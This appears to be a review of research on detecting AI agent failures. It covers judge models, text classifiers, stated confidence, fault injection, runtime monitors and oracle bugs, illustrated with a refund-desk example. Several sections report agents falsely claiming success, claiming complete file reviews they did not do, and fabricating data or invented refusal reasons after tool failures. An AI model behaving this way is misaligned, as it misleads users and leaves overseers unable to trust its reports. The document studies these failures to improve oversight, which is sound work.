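Most models also handled simulated tool faults well, but that test seems to have been mild. The software triggered a fault, such as a timeout, on 20% of tool calls. According to the published pseudocode, it then retried the call itself up to three times, with success chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries would fail in about 10% of cases, so an error would reach the agent on only about 2% of calls.

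The team acknowledges that its changes cover only some of what agents meet in practice. It recommends using testbeds that can generate many variations of a task, with renamed fields, reordered replies and adjustable fault rates, and retesting regularly as real systems change. The tester still has to run each variation several times, which multiplies the number of runs. After a single run with a renamed field, the tester can't tell whether a failure came from the new name or would have happened anyway.

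## Studies that compare warning signals with the true outcome

A company that deploys a refund agent sees only one run of each customer's request, so it can't measure how often the agent would fail on that request. It has to use signals such as the agent's closing message or a judge model's verdict to decide whether a person should check the result. Researchers have used known-answer testbeds to measure how far a company can trust these signals.

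### Grading a signal

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs at a simulated refund desk and 200 of them fail. A judge model reads every transcript and flags the runs that look like failures:

| | Run failed | Run succeeded | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

The tester can calculate three measures from this table:

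- **Sensitivity** is the share of failures that the judge flags, here 160 of 200, or 80%.
- **Specificity** is the share of successes that it leaves alone, here 720 of 800, or 90%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged runs that really failed, here 160 of 240, or 67%.

If the company switches to a better agent that fails only 2% of the time, and the judge keeps the same sensitivity and specificity, 20 of 1,000 runs fail and the judge flags 16 of them. It also flags 98 of the 980 successes. Only 16 of the 114 flagged runs are failures, so precision falls from two-thirds to 14%.

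If f is the failure rate, then

```
precision =               sensitivity × f
            ---------------------------------------------
            sensitivity × f + (1 − specificity) × (1 − f)
```

The failure rate on a testbed depends on how hard the designers made the tasks, so precision on the testbed rarely applies to a deployed agent. A company can instead calculate precision for its own agent from the testbed's sensitivity and specificity and an estimate of the agent's real failure rate. This works only if the agent's real failures are about as easy to notice as its simulated ones.

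Many signals are scores instead of yes-or-no flags, so the tester has to choose the score at which to raise an alarm. AUROC, defined earlier, avoids this choice by comparing the score of every failure with the score of every success. A tie counts as half, as in *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026). If three failures have suspicion scores of 90, 60 and 30, and four successes have scores of 50, 30, 20 and 10, there are 12 pairs. The failure scores higher in ten of them and ties in one, so the AUROC is 10.5/12, or 0.875.

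For a yes-or-no flag, AUROC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. The judge in the example therefore has an AUROC of 0.85 whether the agent fails 20% or 2% of the time. A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that many of the flagged runs are failures.

### When the oracle is wrong

These calculations assume that the oracle is always right. Suppose instead that it passes a quarter of the true failures at random. Of the 200 failures in the first example, 50 now count as successes. The judge still flags 80% of them, which is 40 runs:

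| | Oracle: fail | Oracle: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 120 | 240 |
| Not flagged | 30 | 730 | 760 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

Measured specificity falls from 90% to about 86% (730 of 850), and measured precision from 67% to 50%. The judge hasn't changed, but 40 of its correct warnings are now counted as false alarms. Measured sensitivity stays at 80% because the oracle's errors are random.

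Oracle errors that aren't random can make a signal look better than it is. If the 50 runs that the oracle wrongly passed include all 40 failures that the judge missed, the judge will appear to catch every failure. This could happen if both overlook the same problem, such as an agent issuing refunds without asking the customer to confirm. Reading a sample of the apparent false alarms will reveal failures that only the oracle missed. To find failures that both missed, the tester also has to read some runs that both passed.

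### False success on two testbeds

Advani tested judge models and simple text classifiers on saved runs from two testbeds. The larger set is the 9,876 τ²-bench runs mentioned earlier, which come from a public leaderboard and include agents based on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. To find the false successes, Advani searched the closing messages of the 1,730 failures for two lists of phrases. A message with a phrase like "has been processed" and none like "I'm unable to" counted as a false success, and the reverse counted as an honest failure. The other 361 messages contained both kinds of phrase or neither, and Advani classed them as ambiguous.

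Human labels matched the automatic ones for 91.5% of 200 sampled failures. The sample excluded the ambiguous group, which may contain more false successes. False successes could therefore make up more than the reported 36% of failures, and would make up 56% if every ambiguous run were a false success.

False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail domains, but only 3% in telecom (15 of 442). In telecom, the simulated customer can independently check whether the agent's work had the right effect. Advani hypothesizes that this prevents false claims, but telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer can make such a check. The share also varied by model, from 13% of failures for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model often reasoned about why an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

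The smaller set has 1,879 failed AppWorld runs. AppWorld agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" in a status field, so Advani didn't need to interpret any wording. Advani excluded runs with no status, and also excluded two of the four agent designs because they always wrote "success" when they finished. Of the 1,879 failures, 1,425 had the status "success" and 454 had "fail", so 76% were false successes. The published counts also imply that these agents wrote "success" about 2,000 times and were right less than a third of the time. But the agents used GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, which all date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

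### Judges and text classifiers

On τ²-bench, Advani asked five judge models whether the agent had completed the customer's task. The judges read the whole transcript, the transcript without its closing message, or only the customer's requests and the tool activity. In other versions, they followed a checklist or worked through the conversation turn by turn. The best AUROC for separating false successes from real ones was 0.64, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Giving Sonnet the task specification, with the list of expected actions, produced 0.63.

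Confident wording seems to have misled the judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of them scored completion 0.27 to 0.36 higher in runs where the agent used phrases like "successfully" than in runs where it admitted failure. All five judges were older models than the strongest agents they graded, so a current model might judge better.

The text classifiers count words and two-word phrases in a transcript, give less weight to those that appear in most transcripts, and learn which are associated with false success. They reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks absent from their training data, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

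This comparison may overstate the classifiers' accuracy. Advani selected false successes by the wording of their closing messages but included every real success. Some tasks correctly end with a refusal or a transfer to a human, so a classifier can score better by recognising that a message claims a completed action, without telling true claims from false ones. In Advani's checks, removing the 30 most useful phrases barely changed the result, and a classifier that never saw the closing message still reached 0.92. But these checks used tasks that also appeared in the training data, and a transfer may be detectable from earlier in the conversation. A better test would include only runs in which the agent claims success.

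On AppWorld, a classifier that used only the sequence of tool calls reached an AUROC of 0.95 at separating false successes from failures that the agent had admitted. A company could make this distinction perfectly by reading the status field. Companies need to separate false successes from real ones, and the result doesn't show whether the classifier can do that, because every run in the set had failed.

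The judges' AppWorld results have the same problem. Advani again asked them whether the agent had completed its task, and the correct answer was "no" for every run, so a perfect judge would give all the runs the same score and have an AUROC of 0.5. The best judge's AUROC of 0.54 isn't evidence that judges miss failures on AppWorld.

Advani calculates how many false successes a reviewer would find by reading the most suspicious 10% of τ²-bench runs. The classifier would catch 72% of the false successes with a precision of 50%, while the best judge would catch 13% with a precision of 58%. The judge's precision is higher only because nearly half the runs in its sample were false successes, compared with about 7% in the classifier's. At 7%, the judge's precision would be about 11%. The classifier's figures are probably too optimistic, because its results for 5%, 10% and 20% of runs imply an AUROC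 of roughly 0.9 or more, which it reached only when its training data included the same tasks.

The classifiers worked well on runs by models not seen in training, with average AUROCs of 0.91 on τ²-bench and 0.86 on AppWorld. They did much worse in a new domain, scoring between 0.66 and 0.70 when trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse. Adding 50 to 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised the simplest classifier's score to between 0.79 and 0.83. A company could produce such examples with a known-answer testbed for its own domain, but the classifier would then have to transfer from simulated runs to real ones.

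### Claims of success

The easiest signal to collect is the agent's own claim of success. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that operates a desktop computer on 361 tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. These tasks run real applications instead of a mock backend, but a program scores each result. The agent claimed success in 331 runs and was right in 267 of them, a precision of 80.7%. The claims of a weaker agent, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, had a precision of 44.9%.

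The stronger agent's claims of success were right 80.7% of the time, but it succeeded in 80.3% of all tasks, so a reviewer learns almost nothing from a claim. It claimed success in 64 of its 71 failures, and the other seven ended because it ran out of steps or a content filter stopped it. It never used the command for reporting failure in about 9,100 calls. The weaker agent succeeded in only 32.1% of tasks, so its claims were right less often but were more informative. In CodeActionBench, a claim raised the chance of success by more than 20 percentage points for two of the agents described earlier. The value of a claim therefore has to be measured separately for each agent and kind of task.

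Some agents wrote about their difficulties and then claimed success. During one failed run, the desktop agent wrote, "Wait, I've been going in circles." Kumar and colleagues found such statements in 83% of failures and 45% of successes. The frequency of these statements distinguished failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.76, much better than the agent's final claim did.

### Stated confidence

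A confidence rating from 0 to 100 could carry more information than a claim of success, but the evidence is mixed. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested five agents on CORE-Bench, where an agent must reproduce results from scientific papers by running their code. After each run, the agent rated its confidence. The agents passed 93% of runs, but their average confidence was only 32.1%. No agent's ratings distinguished its successes from its failures better than random guessing.

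Their confidence fell as the number of failed commands rose, but that number was unrelated to the final result. A good agent may hit several errors while installing old software and still get the right answer. However, the sample is small. With 39 tasks, five runs each and a 7% failure rate, each agent had only about 14 failed runs on average, probably concentrated on a few tasks.

Other agents are too confident. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report that some agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded only 22% of the time. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) also found overconfidence with all three of its methods. It concludes that the ratings can help rank runs, but a tester must adjust them against known outcomes before reading them as probabilities. If runs rated at 90 succeed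 60% of the time on a testbed, the tester can treat a rating of 90 as 60%. This adjustment makes the ratings more accurate as probabilities but doesn't improve their AUROC, because the order of the runs stays the same.

The best result for stated confidence comes from research tasks. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked five open-weight models to search the web for answers to difficult questions and state their confidence at every step. The confidence stated at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85 for separating correct from incorrect answers, with a range of 0.74 to 0.92 across models and benchmarks. A judge model compared each answer with a known correct one, which is easier than judging a whole run.

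The same ratings were nearly useless earlier in a run. Halfway through, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even after 90% of the steps none reached 0.70. Agents often abandoned one line of search for another, so their early confidence was about an approach they later dropped. The study's advice is to let a run finish and restart it if the final confidence is low. Restarting isn't safe for a refund agent if the first run has already paid out the money.

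These agents may have done better than the CORE-Bench agents because they could check their answers against the clues in the search question. An agent that finds a person who matches all the clues has good reason to be confident. At Dana's refund desk, an agent that never looked at the delivery dates has no similar way to notice that it refunded the wrong lamp. The research agents also failed much more often, which makes AUROC easier to estimate.

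Confidence can also be measured from the probabilities that a language model assigns to its own words. Kumar and colleagues found that these probabilities did not predict failure after controlling for run length. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) found that they were the weakest predictor, and that signals from inside the model were the best in all nine combinations of model and task environment. A model can assign high probability to the words "Your refund is done" even when the agent has refunded the wrong item.

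### Claims about the work itself

An agent can also misreport what it did, whether or not the result is correct. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents based on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs. The models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6. Each collection was short enough for the model to read at once, so the agents could have read every file.

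A program checked which files each agent had opened. It used a generous rule that counted a file as covered if the agent saw just one line that appeared in no other file. Even so, the agents missed at least one file in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). A judge model then read each final report and compared it with the program's list:

| Report after an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
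| Did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Only 366 runs covered every file, so at most 47% of the 775 claims of a complete review were true. The share of incomplete runs in which the agent either falsely claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gaps ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When Smyth and colleagues told six of the models to delegate work to other agents, coverage improved, but reports on the remaining incomplete reviews were still misleading in 83% to 100% of cases.

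The files also contained planted defects, so it was possible to check whether the false claims mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that covered every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 77%, but they had told the reader that their review was incomplete.

The rates don't apply to agents' work in general, because the study used only five tasks, which were long and tedious by design. The rates also measure a different problem from Advani's false successes, since an agent can skip half the files and still find every defect, or read every file and reach the wrong conclusion.

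### Signals from the course of a run

A company can also look for signs of failure in the run itself instead of relying on the agent's claims. Failed runs are often longer because the agent gets stuck. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the number of tokens the agent wrote predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.80. Combining run length with phrases such as "not working", unusual timings and unexpected screen changes raised the AUROC to 0.83, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

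CURA is more useful during a run. At each step it adds up evidence that the run looks abnormal:

```
risk = max(0, previous risk + abnormality of this step − 0.5)
```

Normal steps lower the risk total and abnormal steps raise it, and the system sounds an alarm when the total passes a limit. Kumar and colleagues set the limit using only successful runs, to keep false alarms below a chosen rate. With a target false alarm rate of 10%, the alarm caught 42% of failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. The agent failed in nearly 20% of runs, and about 61% of the alarms were correct. If it had failed in only 2% of runs, about 12% would have been correct, by the formula above.

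The alarm caught 61% of failures in tasks that used several applications but none in the document and media-player tasks. Many of the runs it missed were short, looked normal and ended with a confident false claim. It would probably also miss an agent that quickly refunds the wrong item.

Run length is also unreliable across domains. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, tested it on τ-bench, using the final database as ground truth. Transcript length predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.74 on airline tasks but 0.46 on retail tasks, where failed runs were slightly shorter than successful ones. Flagging long retail runs would therefore do worse than chance. Similarity between tool sequences, discussed earlier, has also been only weakly linked to success.

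They obtained better results from activations, the thousands of numbers that a language model computes internally before each action. They recorded the average and spread of each number in successful runs, and measured how far each step of a new run was from those averages:

```
distance = square root of the average of ((number − mean) / spread)²
```

A run's score is the largest distance among its steps. This score had an AUROC of 0.79, which fell to 0.62 when the researchers removed every run with a tool error. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

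Their judge, a 24-billion-parameter model from Mistral, labelled 99% of the runs as failures. Since 596 of the 660 runs had failed, a judge that always answered "fail" would be right 90% of the time. Ranking the runs by the judge's probabilities gave an AUROC of 0.43. The high failure rate also means these agents were much weaker than the ones in Advani's τ²-bench data.

Naagarajan and Streif also found that how well a text signal works can depend on which model simulates the customer. Their measure of how far a transcript differed from successful ones had an AUROC of 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a local open model did. The activation signal's AUROC hardly changed. A text classifier that works well with simulated customers may therefore do worse with real ones.

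AUROCs from different studies are hard to compare because the signals had to separate different kinds of runs:

| Study | Signal | Runs to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, τ²-bench | Best judge model | False successes and real successes | 0.64 |
| Advani, τ²-bench | Text classifier, new tasks | False successes and real successes | 0.83 |
| Advani, AppWorld | Classifier of tool calls, new tasks | False successes and admitted failures | 0.95 |
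| Naagarajan and Streif | Activations | All failures and successes | 0.79 |
| Kumar and colleagues | Number of tokens | All failures and successes | 0.80 |
| Li and colleagues | Final stated confidence | Wrong and right answers | 0.85 |

Only Advani's results are about detecting false success. The τ²-bench comparison left out every run in which the agent admitted failure, so the results don't show that judges are poor at noticing failures in general. The other AUROCs in the table cover all kinds of failure, including some that a reviewer could recognise from the closing message alone.

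### Judges or deterministic checks

Flynt (2026) argues in *GroundEval* that testers should replace judge models with programs wherever an agent's answer depends on stored records. GroundEval logs which documents an agent searches for and opens. A program then compares this log with a "contract" that lists where the agent had to look and which documents were off limits because of their date or the user's permissions.

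In one test, an agent had to find out whether a certain page had been created in a simulated company on 2 March 2026. The page existed, but the agent never opened it and replied that it had not been created. Two judge models scored this answer 0.90 and 0.85 out of 1, and one of them praised the agent for checking all the activity on that date. GroundEval scored the answer 0 and the search 0.27.

The judges saw only the question and the written answer, so they couldn't have known what the agent had opened. This example shows that a judge needs evidence, but not that a judge with the log would have made the same mistake. Flynt gives a better argument for using a program. Checking a search properly requires the log, the access rules, the dates and the list of places to look. Once a tester has written these in a form that a computer can read, a program can apply them exactly and give the same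 score every time.

A deterministic check can be consistently wrong. Another of Flynt's questions was whether an outside contact would have happened without an earlier technical incident. The agent answered that the two were unrelated because they concerned different subjects, and scored 0.06. The program counted them as cause and effect because the designer's configuration linked these kinds of events through a shared record. A human reviewer might reasonably want more evidence of a causal link. The evaluation also covered only 96 questions and one agent model.

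Programs have the clearest advantage over LLM judges when the correct result is a value in a database. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes judges that rejected successful runs because a changed setting or deleted record wasn't visible on the phone's screen. The judges also accepted failed runs in which the agent had done only part of the task or missed a condition such as "cheapest". Comparing database values would settle most of these cases.

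But a database can't show whether an agent explained a refund clearly, promised something the shop doesn't offer or was rude to Dana. Flynt excludes style, persuasion and subjective quality from GroundEval for this reason. A judge can assess these qualities, but the tester has to compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers, because no database value provides the ground truth.

A program and a judge can also be combined. In the study by Smyth and colleagues, a program established which files the agent had opened, and a judge interpreted what the agent's report said about them. A company could similarly have a judge extract the claim "I refunded $48 for O-102" from the closing message and a program look for that refund in the live database. Advani likewise suggests checking transcripts directly against the stored data when mistakes have serious consequences. Such a check would catch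 an agent that claims a refund it never issued, but not one that refunds O-101 and accurately reports doing so. The database would match that claim, and only Dana's request would show that the agent had refunded the wrong lamp.

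## Experiments with deliberately planted faults

A good agent rarely fails on its own, and when it does, the tester may not know why. An agent that refunds Dana's older lamp may have misread the delivery dates or never looked at them. In fault injection, the tester makes a tool misbehave on a chosen call and records exactly what went wrong, so every run contains a fault with a known cause. Testers can also plant faults in the oracle to check its verdicts, but the experiments described here change only what the agents work with.

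### Changing a reply between the tool and the agent

The usual place for a fault is the boundary between the agent and its tools. A small wrapper passes each call to the tool and may replace the reply:

```
fault = (tool: refund, call: 1, reply: "error: timeout")

call_tool(tool, arguments, n):
    reply = tool(state, arguments)
    if tool and n match fault:
        write fault to fault_log
        reply = fault.reply
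    return reply
```

Here the refund goes through but the confirmation gets lost. An agent that tries again without checking will pay Dana twice. A careful agent first calls `list_orders`, finds O-102 marked as refunded and stops. If the wrapper returned the error without running the tool, trying again would be correct. The agent sees the same message in both cases, so the tester has to record whether the data changed as well as which error the agent received.

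The fault log must stay out of the agent's prompt and any transcript that a judge model reads. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) put wrappers around the tools, model calls, safety checks and messages between agents in five applications. Their software writes the type and location of each injected fault to a separate file and removes every sign of the injection from the run's records.

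The effect of a fault is easiest to see by comparing a run that has it with one that doesn't. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, record a normal run and then repeat it with exactly one tool reply changed. A deterministic mock backend makes this comparison simple because both runs can start from the same snapshot, but the tester still needs several runs of each kind.

A fault can also change the right answer. If every call to `refund` fails, the correct terminal state contains no refund, and the agent should tell Dana that the refund failed. The data can't show whether the agent told her, so somebody has to grade the message.

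### Failures that the agent can see

*Failure-Transparent Agents* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests only this last message. Its 100 tasks start after a tool has failed, for example because an attachment was missing or a program had crashed. The model receives the request and the failed result and has to reply. It can't choose another tool or try again, so the test measures honest reporting separately from skill at recovery.

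Six models answered every task twice under each of three sets of instructions, and people labelled all 3,600 replies. The first set only asked for an accurate and helpful answer. The second also told the model not to claim anything it hadn't observed. The third required four labelled fields: status, evidence, limitation and next action.

| | Ordinary instructions | Told to be transparent | Required format |
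|---|---|---|---|
| False success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented details | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful reply | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The plain instruction helped some models much more than others. It lowered the false success rate from 34.0% to 3.0% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only from 26.5% to 20.5% for NVIDIA's Nemotron Super 3. With the required format, no model's rate exceeded 2%. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest baseline rate, 6.0%, even though the other models were more capable.

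The 22.8% depends heavily on how the requests were worded. A fifth of the tasks forced the model to choose between given answers, and another fifth asked it to conceal the failure. In the first three models tested, false success reached 85% on the forced choices and was common when the user asked for concealment. It was close to zero on neutral requests, urgent requests and requests that hinted at an expected answer. A company whose customers rarely make forced-choice or concealment requests should therefore expect a much lower rate.

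Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks include no working tools. A model that reported failure every time would have a perfect false-success score, and the experiment can't test whether the required format makes agents deny real successes. They also don't report whether a second person would have labelled the replies the same way, and the labellers could tell from the format which instructions the model had received.

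### Failures that look like successes

A tool can also fail without reporting an error. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) compared these failures with ones that the tool reports. They wrote 1,024 questions about fictional internal records, such as a bank balance or a product's stock. The model had to call the one tool that could answer, and the tool always returned something unusable. In two of the eight fault types, the reply carried an error status. In the other six, the status was "ok", but the value was missing, unreadable or out of date.

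The main analysis covers 688 questions that the tool was supposed to be able to answer. A judge model called a reply dishonest if it presented a value that the tool hadn't supplied, or refused for an invented reason such as a privacy policy. The overall rate was 14.1%, but it varied greatly with the type of fault:

| Fault | Status in the reply | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| Value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | ok | 45.3% |
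| Unreadable value | ok | 23.3% |
| Out-of-date value | ok | 18.6% |
| Needed field missing | ok | 14.0% |
| Empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| Reply cut off | ok | 3.5% |
| Server error | error | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 0.0% |

The zeros match the results for neutral requests in the other experiment. Models generally report a failure honestly when the tool signals it and nobody pushes them to hide it.

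The highest rates probably overstate the danger to users, because Sethi and colleagues also count a reply as fabrication if it repeats the unusable value as the answer. "Your balance is [REDACTED]" is a bad reply, but it will deceive far fewer people than "Your balance is $4,182.30", and the published rates don't separate the two.

As with the required format, a small addition to the prompt had a large effect. When the model had to state before its answer whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED, the share of dishonest replies fell to 0.87%. Of the 688 replies, 92 improved and one got worse. Telling the model to check the tool's output, without giving it a way to declare failure, left the rate between 4.5% and 6.5%.

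Sethi and colleagues propose the status line as a warning signal that software can read. At least 99.7% of the replies marked FAILED were honest. But every retrieval in the benchmark had failed, so a model that always wrote FAILED would do just as well. To use the line this way, a company would also need to know how often the model writes FAILED after a good reply. The main results come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, although three other models showed the same pattern under the conditions tested.

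Mazumder and Lia found the same weakness in agents that could continue working after the fault. In one scenario, an agent had to find India's current population, and the software replaced the tool's figure of about 1.43 billion with the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. The tool's altered reply included the year, but three of five agents presented the old figure as current. The best agent passed 105 of the 120 scenarios, but only 29 of the 40 with stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data. The weakest passed 13 of those 40.

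### Finding a planted fault from the outside

A monitor has to detect a fault without seeing the log. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) tested this with bundles of ten accounting documents, such as invoices, purchase orders and bank statements, from fictional manufacturers. The 220 runs covered 20 clean bundles, 100 bundles with exactly one planted error each, such as quantities that didn't match across documents, and clean versions of those 100.

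An early-stage auditing system processed the documents while automatic monitors checked for signs of trouble, such as incomplete extraction or unusual timing. The monitors raised alarms in the same pattern whether or not a bundle contained an error.

Two defects in the auditing system explain much of this. It treated every document as an invoice, so it mishandled bank statements and shipping records even when they were correct. This alone caused one monitor to raise about 46 alarms in every run. The component meant to compare documents received no related documents, so it could not detect differing quantities and passed everything.

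Boston and colleagues conclude that the defects masked the planted errors. This is plausible, but they didn't repeat the test with the defects repaired. The monitors mostly measured how the system processed documents, and even in a working system, a wrong quantity might not change the processing time or the number of extracted fields. The testbed's simulator also mistakenly counted hidden macOS files as missing documents, which caused 220 of the 243 serious findings that the rules sent to human reviewers.

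In the telemetry study by Zhang and colleagues, the monitor was a language model that read a record of every call in a run, with its timing and most inputs and outputs. The data include 250 runs with a planted fault and 25 without. The faults were of ten equally common types, including failed tools, slow tools, corrupted replies and bypassed safety checks. Random guessing would name the correct type 10% of the time. The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, named it in 24.8% of cases, and smaller models in 13.6% to 19.2%. No model identified both the type and the location in more than 22% of cases.

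Some of these faults may be impossible to recognise from a single run. If a corrupted reply gives the price of Dana's lamp as $84, for example, the run may look normal. To confirm that each fault had changed the run, Zhang and colleagues compared it with a clean run on the same input. The diagnosing model normally didn't see the clean run. Supplying it raised the detection of oversized replies by up to 55 percentage points but didn't solve the problem of detecting bypassed safety checks. A deployed agent's run has no clean version to compare it with. These scores measure whether the model named the fault, and a monitor might notice that something is wrong without knowing what.

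### Whether the agent could have known

Suppose the wrapper swaps the delivery dates of Dana's two lamps in every reply from `list_orders`. O-101 now appears to be yesterday's delivery, so the agent refunds it, receives the number R-1 and tells Dana that the refund is done. The oracle finds a refund for the wrong lamp, and the tester records a false success.

But the refund desk has only two tools, and neither shows the true dates. A perfect agent would have made the same mistake, so the run doesn't measure how careful this agent is. The test would be fairer if the agent also had a tool that showed the carrier's delivery record. An agent that checked the record before refunding anything would see that the dates disagreed.

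In *SSCBench*, He, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that, in fault-injection tests generally, a false value tests whether an agent weighs evidence only if the agent can obtain contradicting evidence before using the value. They built 120 cases from τ-bench and accepted each one only after demonstrating that the agent could do this through the normal tools.

A route doesn't guarantee that the agent will take it. In one type of fault, a tool reports that it has changed a flight reservation but leaves the stored reservation as it was. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main set of 141 runs, agents relied on the false report 101 times:

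| When the contrary evidence appeared | Runs |
|---|---|
| Before the agent relied on the report | 17 |
| Afterwards | 27 |
| Never | 57 |

In all 101 runs, a false report spread into the agent's work. In only 17 did the agent disregard evidence it already had. In the other 84, it could have looked for the evidence but hadn't done so in time. A prompt that tells agents to verify their changes might get them to look in time without stopping them from disregarding what they find. The models also differed in how often they had the evidence in time, from all 29 of GPT-5.6 Luna's runs to none of DeepSeek-v4-pro's 30.

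He and colleagues also tested two DeepSeek models without contrary evidence, by altering the true reservation to agree with the false report. Reliance on the report rose from 47 of 56 runs to 56 of 56. No agent could have done better in the altered runs, because nothing contradicted the report, so the 100% is not a sign of gullibility. Comparing the two results shows that the contrary evidence made a difference in nine runs, which neither figure shows alone.

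Automatic judges can also misreport what an agent did. One judge method, given a description of the planted fault, reported that the agent had relied on the false value in 16 of 30 runs where it hadn't, apparently because it detected the fault and attributed it to the agent.

### Multiplying errors over many calls

Most of these experiments plant one fault per run. In a long task, any of the replies might be wrong. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, propose a simple model for this:

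```
success = δ^k
```

δ is the probability that the environment answers a call correctly, and k is the number of calls. If 95% of replies are correct, a ten-call task succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Ding and Wang use this to argue that companies should make their services more predictable for agents.

The formula assumes that errors are independent. Suppose instead that a service is down for 5% of customers and works perfectly for the rest. Replies are still correct 95% of the time, but 95% of ten-call tasks succeed instead of 60%. Ding and Wang recognise that clustered errors can raise the success rate this way.

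It also assumes that one wrong reply makes a run fail, but a run can succeed despite a silent fault. In the reservation test, agents avoided relying on the false report in 40 of 141 runs.

Recovery matters even more. If an agent can try each call twice and errors are independent, the chance of at least one correct reply rises from 95% to 99.75%, and the chance that all ten calls succeed rises from 60% to about 98%. Ding and Wang reply that time and cost limit the number of retries, but one retry per call is enough here if the agent retries when it needs to.

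Mazumder and Lia test that condition. On their weakest agent, automatic retries raised success after timeouts and similar errors from as low as 30% to 100%. Their software puts a fault in only one call, so a retry gets a good reply, which makes recovery easier than in a long outage. With stale data, success stayed at three or four cases in ten whichever remedy they tried. The assumption that agents don't recover is therefore wrong for many visible errors and closer to the truth for silent ones. If half of the wrong replies are visible and the agent recovers from all of them, the ten-call success rate is about 78% (0.975¹⁰).

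Ding and Wang outline an experiment to test the formula on τ-bench. A wrapper would replace a set share of tool replies, from none to 30%, with plausible but wrong ones. Three agent designs would each complete at least 200 runs at each of five fault levels. The paper gives a protocol and expected results, not a finished experiment. At 8 cents a run, as in the earlier budget, the minimum 3,000 runs would cost about $240.

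The protocol needs one correction because its formula predicts 100% success with no planted faults, but agents fail some τ-bench tasks even when every reply is correct. A fairer version would multiply δ^k by the agent's success rate without faults. Otherwise the fit would attribute the agent's own mistakes to the environment.

### How often the faults occur in service

A planted fault shows what an agent does when a tool fails in a certain way, but not how often tools fail that way, because the tester sets how often each fault occurs. Sethi and colleagues found that 14.1% of replies were dishonest, averaged over eight types of fault that they made equally common. The rate averaged 18.8% for the six silent types and 0% for the two with an error status.

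If a company's tools signaled 90% of their faults and the rest were an even mix of the silent types, the same model would reply dishonestly after about 1.9% of faults. If half the faults were timeouts and half were redacted values, the rate would be almost 23%. To estimate its own rate, the company has to weight the testbed's result for each fault type by how often that type occurs in service. It can count timeouts and error codes in its logs, but a stale value looks like any other tool reply, so to count those it would have to compare a sample of replies with the records they came from.

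## Audits that found wrong answers in the testbeds

The program that grades the runs, called the oracle, can also have unintended faults. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) reports one in τ-bench's oracle. In Chen's experiments, the fault raised the combined success rate of four agents from 65.5% to 94.3%, although the oracle's first verdict on each run was correct.

### An oracle that left its answer in the database

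The designer of the refund desk ran the reference solution on a separate copy of the data. τ-bench runs it in the database that the agent has just used. If the refund desk worked the same way, a run could go like this:

1. The agent refunds the wrong lamp, O-101, and the session ends.
2. The oracle, which τ-bench calls its reward function, computes a hash of the database as the agent left it.
3. It resets the database to the starting data and runs the reference solution, which refunds O-102.
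4. It computes a second hash. The two hashes differ, so it returns a fail, which is correct.
5. It finishes without putting the agent's version back. The database now shows a refund for O-102.
6. Another program calls the oracle again to score the same run. This time the first hash also comes from the reference solution's data, so the hashes match and the run passes.

τ-bench's own software uses the verdict from step 4 and doesn't read the database again, so this bug did not affect the scores it produced. Chen's harness, the software that ran the agents and recorded the results, scored each run separately after the session had ended, as in step 6. Chen describes the problem as an integration failure, because the unsafe function came from τ-bench and the second reading from Chen's own code. With the two combined, even an agent that changed nothing and said goodbye passed the database check.

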